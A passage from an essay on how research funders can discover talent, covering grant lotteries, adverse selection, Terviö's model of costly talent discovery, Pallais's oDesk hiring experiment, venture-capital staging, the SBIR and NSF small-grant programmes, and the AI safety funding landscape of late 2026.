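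But most such studies have results only for the proposals that won, the same problem Li and colleagues had with interviews. If reviewers have already removed the weak proposals, their scores may not seem to predict success among the rest, even though the screening worked. A lottery among proposals above a threshold helps, because those with middling scores are as likely to be funded as those with high ones. The funder can keep the scores secret until the projects finish and then check whether the high scorers did better. To test the threshold itself, it would also have to fund a few applications that fell below it.

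A lottery also creates a fair comparison between winners and losers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues treated the New Zealand draw like a medical trial in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, but had only 88 researchers to compare.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for its £10,000 small grants since 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70%, and that around 60% of them pass the threshold. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that non-white researchers' share of applications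 rose from 25% to 35% after the change, and their share of awards from 19% to 34%. Hetan Shah, the academy's chief executive, had not expected the lottery to change who applied.

Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, checked whether the lottery was responsible by comparing the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programmes. They estimate that it attracted about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. (Emond works for the academy.)

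A wider pool of applicants helps a funder looking for unknown talent, but it also creates work. The academy hoped to reduce the burden on its assessors. Checking an application against a threshold is quicker than ranking it, but the latest round had over 1,100 applications to check instead of about 600. Nobody yet knows whether the research is better or worse, and the academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to find out.

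The main objection to these lotteries is that a clearly stronger proposal can lose to a weaker one. How much this matters depends on how well reviewers can judge applicants' ability. Suppose a funder can support a third of the applicants who pass the threshold, and those applicants' ability has a spread of 10 points. If reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.1 with ability, choosing the top third instead of drawing lots raises the average ability of grantees by about 1 point. If the correlation is 0.45, the same as for one completed project, it raises the average by about 5 points. Wang describes a compromise in which the funder supports the clear winners and draws lots only among proposals near the funding line, where the ranking is too uncertain to trust.

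### People whom others have turned down

A lone funder faces what economists call adverse selection, and a lottery doesn't solve it. Some people apply to the funder because every other funder rejected them, often for good reasons. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. If a funder likes an applicant more than other funders do, that is some evidence that the funder is mistaken.

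In the invented example, an applicant with one approval and one independent rejection from equally accurate judges has a 21% chance of being strong, which is above the 11% break-even point for a $200,000 grant. A second independent rejection lowers the chance to 8%, so the funder should refuse even though its own judge approves.

An applicant without funding hasn't necessarily been assessed, however. Other funders may never have seen the application, may have run out of money, or may not cover the field. If there is only a 50% chance that each of the two funders assessed the applicant, the chance that the applicant is strong is about 27%, and the grant is worth making. Phoning the other funders can therefore be very valuable. It is also often the only way to learn why they rejected someone, because *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* reports that most rejections of projects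 within a fund's scope are about the person or how well the person suits the project, and grantmakers rarely publish such reasons.

When the funder calls, it should ask whether the others decided independently. If the second funder refused only because the first one had, the two rejections count as one, and the chance is back to 21%. Funders who share their opinions too early can all repeat the same mistake, and an applicant with one unlucky review may then have nowhere else to apply.

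Another reply is that early funders should worry less about backing failures than about missing a rare success. This is right when a success is worth many times the cost of a failure, and the 11% threshold already accounts for that difference in value. Funders still need to adjust for rejections, because rejections also make success less likely.

The reply is weakest for projects that could do harm. If ten funders each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, and any of them can pay for it alone, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A funder who wants to back a project that others have refused as dangerous should need much better evidence than one who wants to support a student for six months to write a paper, where the grant is likely the most the funder could lose.

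## Who has reason to pay for discovering talent

A funder that makes a small grant pays the full cost of testing the researcher, but anyone who later hires or funds that researcher can use the result. Ordinary employers have the same problem, which discourages them from trying new people. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) models a market in which nobody can tell how talented a newcomer is until they have done the job once, after which everybody knows. Workers can't commit to staying with the employer that gave them their first chance, and they can't afford to pay for the trial themselves. When a newcomer turns out well, rival employers bid their pay up to match their talent, so the employer that took the risk gains little or nothing from the discovery.

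Autor (2026), in lecture slides also called *Superstars and Mediocrities*, illustrates the model with film stars. Every film costs $4 million, a film is exactly as good as its star, and talent is spread evenly between 0 and 100. A newcomer's first film has an expected quality of 50, so studios break even on newcomers if each point of quality brings in $80,000. If a studio's newcomer turns out to be a 90, the star's next film will bring in $7.2 million, but rivals will bid the star's fee up to $3.2 million, which leaves the studio with no profit.

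A star who turns out to be a 55 keeps working too, because their films are still better than the average newcomer's. No studio has a reason to make worse films while it searches for another 90, whom its rivals could then hire away. Everybody above 50 therefore stays for a full career of 16 films, and the average film has a quality of 72. If newcomers could pay studios $1.5 million for their first role, studios would try many more of them, only those above 80 would stay, and average quality would rise to 80. The highest fee would fall from $4 million a film to $1 million, because good stars would be easier to find. Autor concludes that talent is not fundamentally scarce but is costly to discover.

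### How good a veteran should be to keep the job

Call anybody who has completed the trial a veteran, and let ψ be the lowest talent at which a veteran should keep the job. To get the highest average talent in the long run, the market should set ψ so that

**ψ − mean = T × (1 − F(ψ)) × (E[θ | θ ≥ ψ] − ψ)**

Here θ is a person's talent, the mean is the average talent of newcomers, T is the number of periods a person can work after the trial, and F(ψ) is the share of newcomers whose talent is below ψ.

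The left side is the expected loss during the trial from replacing a veteran of talent ψ with a newcomer, who will on average do worse. The right side is the expected benefit. The newcomer has a probability of 1 − F(ψ) of turning out better than the veteran, and the last bracket is how much better such a newcomer is on average. The market gets that improvement in each of the T periods that follow.

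Suppose talent is spread evenly between 0 and 1, T is 4, and a veteran has a talent of 0.6. Replacing this veteran with a newcomer means an expected loss of 0.1 during the trial. The newcomer has a 40% chance of being better, by 0.2 on average, for four periods, which is an expected gain of 0.32. The gain is larger than the loss, so the veteran should be replaced, even though they are better than most newcomers. The gain and loss are equal when the veteran's talent is 0.69.

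When newcomers can't pay for their trial, employers keep every veteran who is better than the average newcomer, so the threshold is only 0.5. The table compares the two thresholds for evenly spread talent and for talent that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, in which most people are below average and a few are far above it.

| | Evenly spread talent | Exponential talent |
|---|---|---|
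| Efficient threshold | 0.69 | 1.72 |
| Threshold when newcomers can't pay | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average talent with the efficient threshold | 0.69 | 1.72 |
| Average talent when newcomers can't pay | 0.67 | 1.60 |
| Share of jobs that should go to newcomers | 45% | 58% |
| Share that does when they can't pay | 33% | 40% |

The efficient talent threshold for keeping a veteran always equals the average talent of everyone working in the field, including newcomers. This is much higher than the average talent of applicants.

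Testing too few people lowers average talent more when talent is skewed. The loss is 3.5% if talent is evenly spread and 7% if it is exponentially distributed. Exponential talent varies more, which explains part of the difference, but the loss is still larger when measured in standard deviations of talent (0.12 compared with 0.08). Evenly spread talent stops at 1, so even the best newcomer is not far above a veteran with 0.69. Exponential talent has no upper limit, and newcomers who exceed the threshold of 1.72 do so by an average of 1. If talent follows a power law in which the chance of a talent above x falls as 1/x^1.5, the loss is nearly 10%.

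The loss also depends on how long people can work after the trial. If the trial takes six months, T = 4 corresponds to two more years of research. If only one six-month period is left, perhaps because AI will then take over the work, the efficient threshold for evenly spread talent falls to 0.59 and the loss falls to less than half a percent. A funder that expects little time to remain for human research therefore has little reason to worry that employers are testing too few people.

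### Football managers

English football is a good place to test the model because everyone can see how a manager's teams perform. *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö, 2022) uses four decades of results to estimate the ability experienced managers had shown before a new club hired them. About 40% of these managers were below the threshold that would maximise average ability in the long run, and more than a fifth were worse than the average recent newcomer.

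Terviö's original model explains why clubs hire managers below the efficient threshold who are still better than the average newcomer, but not why they would hire one who is worse. Peeters and his co-authors argue that clubs short of money do so because they can't risk a disaster. A club close to being relegated to a lower division may prefer a manager who is reliably mediocre to a newcomer who could be excellent or terrible.

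They estimate that replacing the mediocre hires with newcomers would raise managers' average ability by 0.1 standard deviations, so the loss from not replacing them is about the same size as in the two invented cases. In Erasmus School of Economics' *Are coaches of top-tier football clubs actually mediocre?*, Peeters equates this to two or three managers of the standard of Jürgen Klopp or Pep Guardiola per generation.

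A small fund can be in the same position as a club near relegation. If its donors will stop giving after one embarrassing grant, it has a reason to keep renewing the grant of a research group that is dependable but not very good. A donor who wants the fund to find new people should therefore commit money for several years and say in advance that many of the grants may fail.

### An experiment with 952 jobs

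The football evidence shows that employers sometimes choose worse people than they could, but not what would happen if somebody paid for more trials. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested this by paying for trials herself. She invited data-entry workers on oDesk, a website where employers hired remote workers from around the world, to apply for a job of about ten hours. Of the 3,767 who applied and asked for $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random and used the rest as a control group.

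Pallais rated the workers she hired from one to five, based on their measured performance, and the ratings appeared on their public profiles. All of them could receive a brief, uninformative comment saying that it had been a pleasure to work with them. Half could also receive a detailed comment on whether they had met the deadline and followed the instructions, and how their speed and accuracy compared with other workers'. She then tracked what all the applicants earned from other jobs on oDesk.

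| Average earnings over the next two months | Not hired | Hired, brief comment | Hired, detailed comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with no previous oDesk job | $10 | $27 | $30 |
| Workers with previous oDesk jobs | $121 | $101 | $187 |

For workers without a previous job, being hired roughly tripled their earnings and raised the share who found any other work from 12% to about 30%. The brief comment made no significant difference to experienced workers, whose profiles already showed ratings from other employers. The detailed comment did help them, because it gave information that ordinary oDesk ratings lacked. Most of those ratings were too generous to be useful. Before the experiment, 64% of low-wage data-entry workers had a rating of exactly five.

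These gains could have come from training rather than information, so Pallais looked for ways to separate the two. The workers spent an average of only 7.6 hours on the job, and she gave them no guidance. Workers who received a detailed comment did the same work as those who didn't, so any extra benefit from the comment can't have come from skills learned on the job.

The timing of the workers' later jobs is evidence against the possibility that other employers were impressed simply because somebody had hired them. Other employers could see that Pallais had hired a worker as soon as the work began, but the rating appeared 9 to 11 days later. During the week of the job, the workers she had hired were no more likely than the control group to find other work, even though they applied for more jobs. They were more likely than the control group to find other work in the week after the ratings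 appeared.

The evidence is weakest for newcomers, the group that matters most to a funder of untested researchers. Detailed comments raised their earnings by only about $3 more than brief ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For them, the main reason to doubt that training explains the gain is that the job was so short. Some of the gain also came from applying for more work. Workers who got one of the jobs sent about 24 more applications each over the two months than the control group's average of 26. Pallais points out that better prospects would encourage people to apply more, so this fits her explanation. But a first job could also encourage somebody to keep trying even if no other employer saw the rating, and a first grant might do the same.

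Detailed comments could also hurt workers. Among those rated four or five, revealing that someone had missed the deadline lowered that person's earnings by about $35 over two months, compared with late workers whose comments didn't mention it. Revealing that someone had met the deadline raised earnings by $24. But very few of these workers were late, and the estimate of the harm became much less certain when Pallais adjusted for their backgrounds. Comments that placed a worker in the bottom third for speed or accuracy did no measurable harm, perhaps because employers had to click to see those rankings. The university's ethics committee did not allow Pallais to give detailed comments to workers rated below four, so the experiment can't show how much honest comments would have hurt the weakest workers.

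### Who received the benefit

The workers Pallais hired seem to have taken few jobs from other people. She compared types of work on oDesk that her hiring had affected a lot with types it had barely affected, and estimated that total employment rose by 950 hours a week, almost as much as the 1,010 extra hours worked by the people she had hired.

Her middle estimate is that the experiment produced a net benefit of $20,675 over six months, after subtracting the value of everyone's time, including time spent on the test jobs. Her more cautious and more generous assumptions give $2,747 and $37,655. She couldn't assign types of work at random, and the rise in hours over six months was too uncertain to rule out chance, although the rise in the number of jobs was clearer. The evidence that there was a net benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

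Pallais had no use for the data the workers entered, so the project return was zero and all the measured benefit came afterwards. Before subtracting costs, workers received about $52,000 of that benefit and other employers about $2,800. Pallais spent an average of $16.64 on each worker she hired, or about $16,000 in total. A company that had done the same would have lost that money and received almost none of the benefit, which is the problem Terviö described.

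oDesk differs from research funding in ways that make the experiment hard to extend. An employer can judge data entry after ten hours, whereas six months of research still leaves a lot to luck. But a good researcher is also worth far more to later employers than a good typist, so a much less reliable test can still be worth running.

### When the payer cares about the whole field

A charitable funder doesn't need to profit from the people it discovers. If it wants a field of research to succeed and a grantee goes on to do excellent work with somebody else's money, the grant has done what the funder wanted. Terviö's problem then disappears, provided that the funder counts benefits it will never control.

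In the earlier example, a funder spent $20,000 on a test that produced a project worth $10,000 and information worth $47,000. A funder that counts all of the information's value should run the test even if another funder will make the follow-on grant. The project alone loses $10,000, so a funder that counts only the results it can claim as its own should run the test only if it can claim at least 21% of the information's value.

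Many funders want credit, and sometimes they need it, because a fund that raises money every year has to show donors what it achieved. The acknowledgements in a researcher's best paper will usually name whoever paid for the last two years of work. If donors reward the funder that paid for the paper, small funds will gradually shift their grants to researchers who are already well known.

A large funder can correct this by paying for the tests it benefits from. In the example, it takes an average of 6.25 tests to find one person who passes, and together those tests lose $62,500 as projects. The follow-on grant to that person has an expected gain of $293,750, so the large funder could cover the loss and still expect to gain $231,250. It should judge for itself who has passed, because a fee for each success would encourage small funders to pass everyone.

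Terviö's problem also arises when grantees leave for work that the funder doesn't value. A good result makes this more likely, since other employers can use it to decide whom to hire. Suppose half of the strong researchers who pass the test take unrelated jobs before the follow-on grant, while the ordinary ones all stay. The information is then worth $19,000 instead of $47,000. Its value falls by more than half because the funder still gives follow-on grants to all the ordinary researchers who pass. The test would stop covering its cost if about two-thirds of the strong researchers left. A funder that records every departure as a failure will undervalue its tests, because some of those who leave may do useful work in the field at other organisations.

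Employers have more reason than charitable funders to keep results private. Pallais notes that an employer with private information about its workers may be able to keep good ones while paying them less than they are worth, which gives it more reason to hire newcomers. A similar incentive may explain why AI companies run fellowships. A company that has worked with a fellow for months knows much more than outsiders can learn from the fellow's paper, so it has an advantage in deciding whom to recruit. A charitable funder that cares about the field doesn't need this reward, and if it keeps a result private, other funders may have to pay for the same test again.

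If employers compete for proven researchers but neglect newcomers, a charitable funder can do more by testing newcomers than by joining the competition, because an established researcher with three funding offers will probably do the work without a fourth.

### Publishing what the funder learned

These arguments favour publishing assessments, but publication may harm the person assessed while benefiting everybody else. In the same example, 84 of every 100 applicants fail the test, and 3 of those 84 are strong. A second funder that knows they failed should expect another independent test to provide information worth about $10,400 per person, against a $10,000 loss on the project. Whether it runs the test therefore matters little to the field, but it matters a great deal to the 3 strong researchers, who each have a 70% chance of passing the second time.

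Publishing a pass is much more useful, because a second organisation can then treat the researcher as having a 44% chance of being strong without paying for its own test. This is a reason to publish only good results, but if a funder does so consistently, readers will soon infer that an unpublished result is a bad one.

A funder can harm grantees by ending their funding without explaining why. Pallais warns that when an employer has private information, others may think less of a worker whom it doesn't rehire, and grantees can suffer in the same way. A funder that stops because it is closing, as the Long-Term Future Fund is, or because it has run short of money or changed its priorities, should say so publicly. This takes almost no effort and prevents other funders from mistaking its decision for a judgement of the person.

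A published criticism is more dangerous to a researcher than a bad rating was to a data-entry worker. oDesk had thousands of employers, many of whom had probably never seen a given worker's profile, whereas a new researcher may depend on four or five funders who all read the same assessment. The result of a single project is also mostly luck. Applicants who fear a public failure might then choose safe projects, which reveal less about them. Nuño Sempere withheld his assessments of individuals when he reviewed past grants by the Long-Term Future Fund.

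Public assessments also tend to become less honest. Employers on oDesk usually left one or two friendly sentences, although they could have written something more useful. Grantmakers who expect to meet their grantees at conferences have even more reason to be kind. MATS Research's interviews with employers showed that private references are not necessarily more honest.

Pallais's detailed comments suggest a better format, because they reported facts in the same way for every worker who received them. A funder could publish what the researcher planned, what they produced and when, and link to the work so that readers can judge it. It should let the researcher add a reply next to the report, much as oDesk displayed workers' and employers' ratings of each other side by side. The most important facts should come first, since many readers won't read the rest.

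It is better for a funder to share its opinion of a researcher's ability privately, with the researcher's agreement, when another funder or employer asks for it. The opinion then reaches people who are about to make a decision, and they can ask how sure the funder is. However, only people who know whom to ask will get an answer. A funder can reduce this problem by naming a contact in every published report and answering any serious enquiry, including one from an organisation it has never heard of.

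Endorsements from established people can help newcomers until they have results of their own. On oDesk, some experienced workers ran agencies that vouched for newcomers in return for a share of the newcomers' earnings. Stanton and Thomas, whose study Pallais cites, found that belonging to an agency made it much easier to get a first job, but stopped helping once employers could see the worker's own ratings. A mentor's recommendation could similarly help a researcher whose first project went badly, by persuading a second funder to give them another chance.

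## Follow-on funding and the decision to stop

A funder can learn a lot from a small grant and still waste its money, because the information is useful only if somebody acts on it. In the earlier example, a $20,000 test provided information worth $47,000 per applicant because everyone who passed could get a $200,000 follow-on grant. If only one in five of them, chosen at random, could get one, the information would be worth $9,400, which is less than the $10,000 the funder loses on the test project itself.

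A funder with follow-on money can divide one large decision into several smaller ones. The table shows an invented sequence of three grants. A strong researcher who gets the $500,000 grant produces work worth $2.5 million, and any other recipient produces nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, the projects funded by the two smaller grants are also worth nothing.

| Grant | Evidence the funder needs first | Lowest chance of being strong that justifies the grant | Strong researchers who then pass | Others who then pass |
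|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 for a month | A plausible plan | 3.4% | 80% | 30% |
| $60,000 for six months | A small piece of finished work | 7.6% | 70% | 10% |
| $500,000 for two years | A substantial draft that an expert has checked | 20% | | |

The funder finds these minimum chances by working backwards. The $500,000 grant breaks even at a one in five chance of returning $2.5 million. The $60,000 grant can go to people who are less likely to be strong, because the funder can still refuse them the $500,000. The minimum rises at each step because the next grant costs more and the funder has fewer opportunities left to change its mind.

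Suppose 2,000 people apply and 5% of them are strong. The $5,000 grants cost $10 million, and 80 strong researchers and 570 others pass. Giving those 650 people $60,000 each costs $39 million, and 56 strong researchers and 57 others pass. The final grants to these 113 people cost $56.5 million and produce work worth $140 million, so the funder gains $34.5 million after paying for all three rounds. If it skipped the $5,000 grants and gave all 2,000 applicants $60,000 each, it would lose $75 million.

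The sequence also fails if the money runs out near the end. A funder that can afford only half of the final grants loses about $7 million overall. Those grants are still good value, but they are too few to recover the $49 million it spent finding the right people.

### How venture capitalists stage their money

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and usually pay in several rounds. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, describe each round as an experiment. Their example is a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It is worth $100 on average, which is less than it costs. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, after which the project has a 10% chance of success. The project would then be worth $1,000 on average, or $890 more than it costs. Because the chance of a good result is 10%, an investor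 should pay up to $89 for the experiment.

Investors need such experiments because they are bad at predicting which companies will do well. Kerr and his co-authors found that about 55% of American companies that first received early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the money returned. At one successful venture capital firm, the scores partners gave companies at the first investment had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns. The correlation might have been higher if the firm had also invested in the companies it turned down, but the scores did little to predict which of the companies it backed would do best.

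Investors use each round to find out something specific, such as whether the technology works or whether customers will buy the product, and they often stop if the answer is no. Some of the best venture capital firms abandon the largest share of their companies. By 2007, 75% of companies that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 had shut down, compared with 66% of similar companies that hadn't received it. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as all the venture-backed companies had at the start, while the survivors in the comparison group employed two-thirds as many as that whole group had. Kerr and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the money from investors' skill in choosing companies.

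First trials became much cheaper in 2006, when Amazon started renting out computing power and internet companies no longer had to buy their own servers before they knew whether anyone wanted the product. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, give a formula for the lowest chance of passing the first stage that an investor should accept:

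**minimum chance = X / (p × V − Y)**

If a company that passes the first stage has a 40% chance of becoming worth $100 million, and its second round costs $10 million, it is worth an average of $30 million more than that round costs. An investor should then back companies with at least about a 13% chance of passing if the first round costs $4 million. Cutting that cost to $2 million lowers the minimum to about 7%, so companies that are less likely to pass become worth funding.

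Ewens and his co-authors compared industries that benefited from rented computing, such as software and online retail, with industries that didn't, such as drugs and semiconductors. They used data on 8,961 companies that raised their first round between 2002 and 2010. In the industries that benefited, first rounds shrank by about 20% relative to the others, and the number of companies getting one each year rose from about 375 to more than 700. The number of follow-on investments did not rise by as much. Investors backed younger and less experienced founders and were less likely to join the company's board, so the founders who probably needed the most advice got less of it. More of these companies failed, but those that raised a second round had gained 15% to 20% more in value since the first.

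These results suggest that research funders who make first grants smaller and faster will find more unlikely successes, drop more people, and have less time to help each grantee. They may still need as much money for later grants. After servers became cheap, companies that survived for three years had still raised as much in total as earlier ones, because only the first trial had become cheaper.

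### A government grant in two steps

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme copies this structure with public money. At the Department of Energy, small companies compete for a Phase 1 grant of about $150,000, which pays for nine months of work to show that a technology can function. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 grant of about $1 million over two years.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, measured the grants' effects using a regression discontinuity design. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then set the number, which averaged 1.7. A company that just won should therefore be much like one that just lost, so Howell could treat later differences between them as effects of the grant.

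A Phase 1 grant roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital. In an earlier draft of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014) found that this chance rose from 10% to 19% and that the share of companies earning any revenue rose from 52% to 63%. In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, Howell (2019) added employment records and found that winners had about 19% more employees than they would have had without the grant. The number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by about 250% from an average of 12.

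Phase 2 did much less than Phase 1. It doubled citation-weighted patents from an average of 20, about a tenth of the Phase 1 gain per dollar, and had no statistically significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. Even the patent result may overstate the effect of the grants, because the winners may have been better companies to begin with. Each competition had too few Phase 2 applicants to compare companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, so Howell compared all the winners with all the losers.

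The weak results for Phase 2 don't show that follow-on money is useless. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and that a disproportionate share of them had raised venture capital. The rules also barred companies that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors. Many of the most promising companies had gotten their follow-on money from private investors, so the government chose among the rest.

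Those investors seem to have responded to the work the grant paid for rather than the prestige of winning. The officials' rankings did not predict which companies would do well, so a sensible investor would have learned little from the award itself. The chief executive of Oscilla Power, a wave-energy company, told Howell that its Phase 1 work had helped it raise $1.6 million from investors within months. But a prototype can improve a technology as well as reveal its quality, so not all of the effect comes from information.

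A European programme provides a more direct test of prestige. It gave small companies grants averaging €1.6 million, and gave a "Seal of Excellence" to companies that deserved a grant but missed out because the budget had run out. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) found that the grants more than doubled companies' chance of raising private investment, but that the seal alone had no measurable effect.

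The European scheme also offered €50,000 for early feasibility work, but these small grants had no effect on companies' performance. Santoleri and colleagues think the grants were too small and too far from a product. Companies could also apply for the large grant without having had the small one, so the funder's decision on the large grant did not depend on the small one.

In 2014 Howell recommended moving money from Phase 2 to a larger number of Phase 1 grants. That makes sense when private investors are ready to pay for the next stage, but most AI safety research has no product to sell. A funder that followed this advice without arranging charitable follow-on money would find good people and then leave them without support. Howell's evidence on eligibility applies more directly to AI safety. A researcher who drops a bad idea halfway through a small grant may have shown excellent judgement,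 and a rule that ties follow-on money to the original plan would exclude them.

### Exploratory grants that officials rarely made

The US National Science Foundation started its Small Grants for Exploratory Research so that scientists could try an idea before asking for a full grant. The Scientist's *New NSF Program Supports Exploratory Research* describes a biologist, Richard Condit, who wanted to study how trees in tropical forests are related. The foundation called it a great idea but rejected his proposal because he couldn't prove that the method would work. The new programme offered up to $50,000 for one year to test ideas like his.

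Officials could approve these grants without outside reviewers. According to The Scientist's *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*, applications were two to five pages long, and each programme could spend up to 5% of its budget on the grants.

Wagner and Alexander (2013) evaluated the NSF's small grants from 1990 to 2006 in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*. David, who runs a small-grants programme at the Experiment Foundation, reports in *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF* that they found about one in ten grants led to transformative results, and that officials made far fewer grants than the rules allowed. One in ten is a high rate for grants of this size, but it measures the research, not the grants' value as tests. A grant that showed in a few months that an idea was hopeless, and saved the NSF from paying for a full project, would not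 count as transformative.

In 2009 the foundation replaced the programme with two others, EAGER and RAPID, and its director urged officials to spend up to 5% of their budgets on them. David found that combined spending on the two stayed below 3% even in 2020, when the foundation was funding urgent research on COVID-19, and has declined since.

David doesn't know why officials hold back. Cowen blames fixed costs and fear of risky proposals at foundations, and both may play a part here. Urging officials to make more such grants has not worked, so David proposes hiring people whose only job is to make small, fast grants. His programme made about 250 grants in three years, most of them below $10,000. It had one half-time employee, and a few dozen scientists chose the projects.

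### The steps open to an AI safety researcher in late 2026

A new AI safety researcher can now get funding for each step, though from several organisations. The table draws on Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, and on the funders' own pages.

| Source | Sums | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days |
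| BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | Usually $20,000 to $200,000 | About 12 days |
| BlueDot Impact, Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 over 6 to 12 months | About 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Speculation Grants | Set by individuals with budgets of about $400,000 to $500,000 each | Faster than the fund's main round |
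| Lightcone Commons | About $45 million in total in the first round | Second round closes in mid-December |
| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | $200,000 to more than $200 million | No deadline |

BlueDot Impact began by running courses on AI safety and started making grants on a large scale in 2026. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* reports 1,359 awards worth $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. The application takes about 15 minutes, and grantees must send a short report within 60 days of finishing. For people who want to go further, BlueDot's *Programs* lists an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco and an "Incubator Week". During the Incubator Week, potential co-founders try working together and can get up to $200,000.

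Someone who has done well with a grant of a few thousand dollars could next apply for a Career Transition Grant or to the Transformative AI Fund. The fund expects grants above $300,000 to be rare and has ruled out any above about $1 million for now, so a growing project will soon need another source of funding.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, links its Speculation Grants to its main funding rounds. About 40 people can each approve Speculation Grants alone, and an applicant who receives one is guaranteed consideration in the next main round. In the 2026 main round, the fund recommended 115 grants totaling $63 million, an average of about $550,000. Lightcone Commons similarly lets some of the people it invites make grants immediately, and they are paid back in the next round if its donors support the same project.

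Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 for people who want to start organisations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to get started, $2 million to $20 million for an organisation that has shown some promise, and $20 million or more for one that is ready to grow.

### Where a successful grantee can get stuck

Most AI safety funding is not open to general applications. Manifund estimates that 13 funders will give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, though it counts some money twice. The six it lists as accepting general applications account for about $142 million, or 8%. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, is not one of the six. It usually finds grantees through its own research, though it accepts applications under particular calls. Its team that supports training and other field-building also takes general applications for work that fits the team's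 goals. Somebody with an excellent first project that fits none of these may depend on a grantmaker hearing about it by chance. BlueDot tries to help by introducing Seed Grant recipients to Coefficient Giving and to Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors.

Researchers who don't want to run an organisation have fewer sources of follow-on funding. Someone who did well on a six-month grant and wants three years of support to work alone is asking for more than the Transformative AI Fund usually gives, and doesn't fit Project Tailwind. Their realistic next step may be a job, and an employer would need to see the results of the grant.

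A funder can also shrink or close before a grantee applies for more money, which venture capitalists call financing risk. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, but its public database lists only 20 in 2025. A grantee counting on a renewal that year faced much worse odds, however good the work was. Kerr and colleagues explain that larger, less frequent payments reduce this risk but give the funder fewer chances to stop. To keep those chances, a funder can instead set aside the follow-on money when it makes the first grant and release it if the results are good enough.

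### What a large rise in giving would change

Many funders expect far more money soon. The Transformative AI Fund cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but even the lower figure is 20 times Manifund's total for the field in 2026. The fund argues that too few organisations exist to spend so much well, and that funders should start making small grants now because organisations take time to build.

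More follow-on money makes a test more valuable only up to a point. In the earlier example, the $200,000 for a follow-on grant had to come from some other use. If that use would have produced work worth $400,000, the information from the test is worth $15,000. If it would have produced only $200,000, the information is worth $47,000, because the funder gains more by moving money to people who pass. At $150,000, the information is worth $15,000 again, because the funder should now make follow-on grants even to untested applicants. Below about $132,000, the funder should also support people who fail, so the test is worth nothing.

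AI safety is unlikely to reach that last point soon, because bad projects would still use up mentors' and grantmakers' time, and some could do harm. The more immediate risk is that follow-on money arrives late or not at all. A funder that tests hundreds of people in 2027 for donors who appear in 2029 will have old evidence about people who may have taken other jobs. Kerr and colleagues report that companies which first raised venture capital when money was plentiful failed more often, but those that succeeded were worth more. Investors seem to take longer shots when money is plentiful, which is useful as long as enough remains for the next round.

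### Renewals out of sympathy

Grantmakers can find it hard to stop supporting somebody because they may know the person, the person may depend on the income, and mediocre results can be interpreted kindly. In the sequence of three grants, somebody who fails after the $60,000 grant has only a 4.5% chance of being strong. Renewing that grant loses about $45,000 on average, even allowing for the chance that the person does well the second time.

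Issues in Science and Technology's *Reauthorizing the Small Business Innovation Research Program Isn't Enough* describes companies, known as "mills", that live on repeated awards from the US small-business programme for years, sometimes decades, and earn little from anyone else. rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the SBIR Program* calculates that 25 of the 17,563 companies that won awards between 2010 and 2023 received 9% of the money. At the Department of Energy, Howell found that the effect of a grant on patents fell by 20% with each award the company had already won. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, found that the US Air Force's conventional awards, for which officials specify what they want, produced no gain in new technology but made companies more dependent on the programme.

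Venture capitalists bring in a new investor at each round, who has no earlier decision to defend. A research funder can do the same by asking somebody who didn't recommend the first grant to judge the renewal. Kerr and colleagues describe research showing that organisations that can't end failing projects choose safer ones in the first place, so a funder that renews every grant will probably become reluctant to fund unusual applicants.

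### Capable people with one bad project

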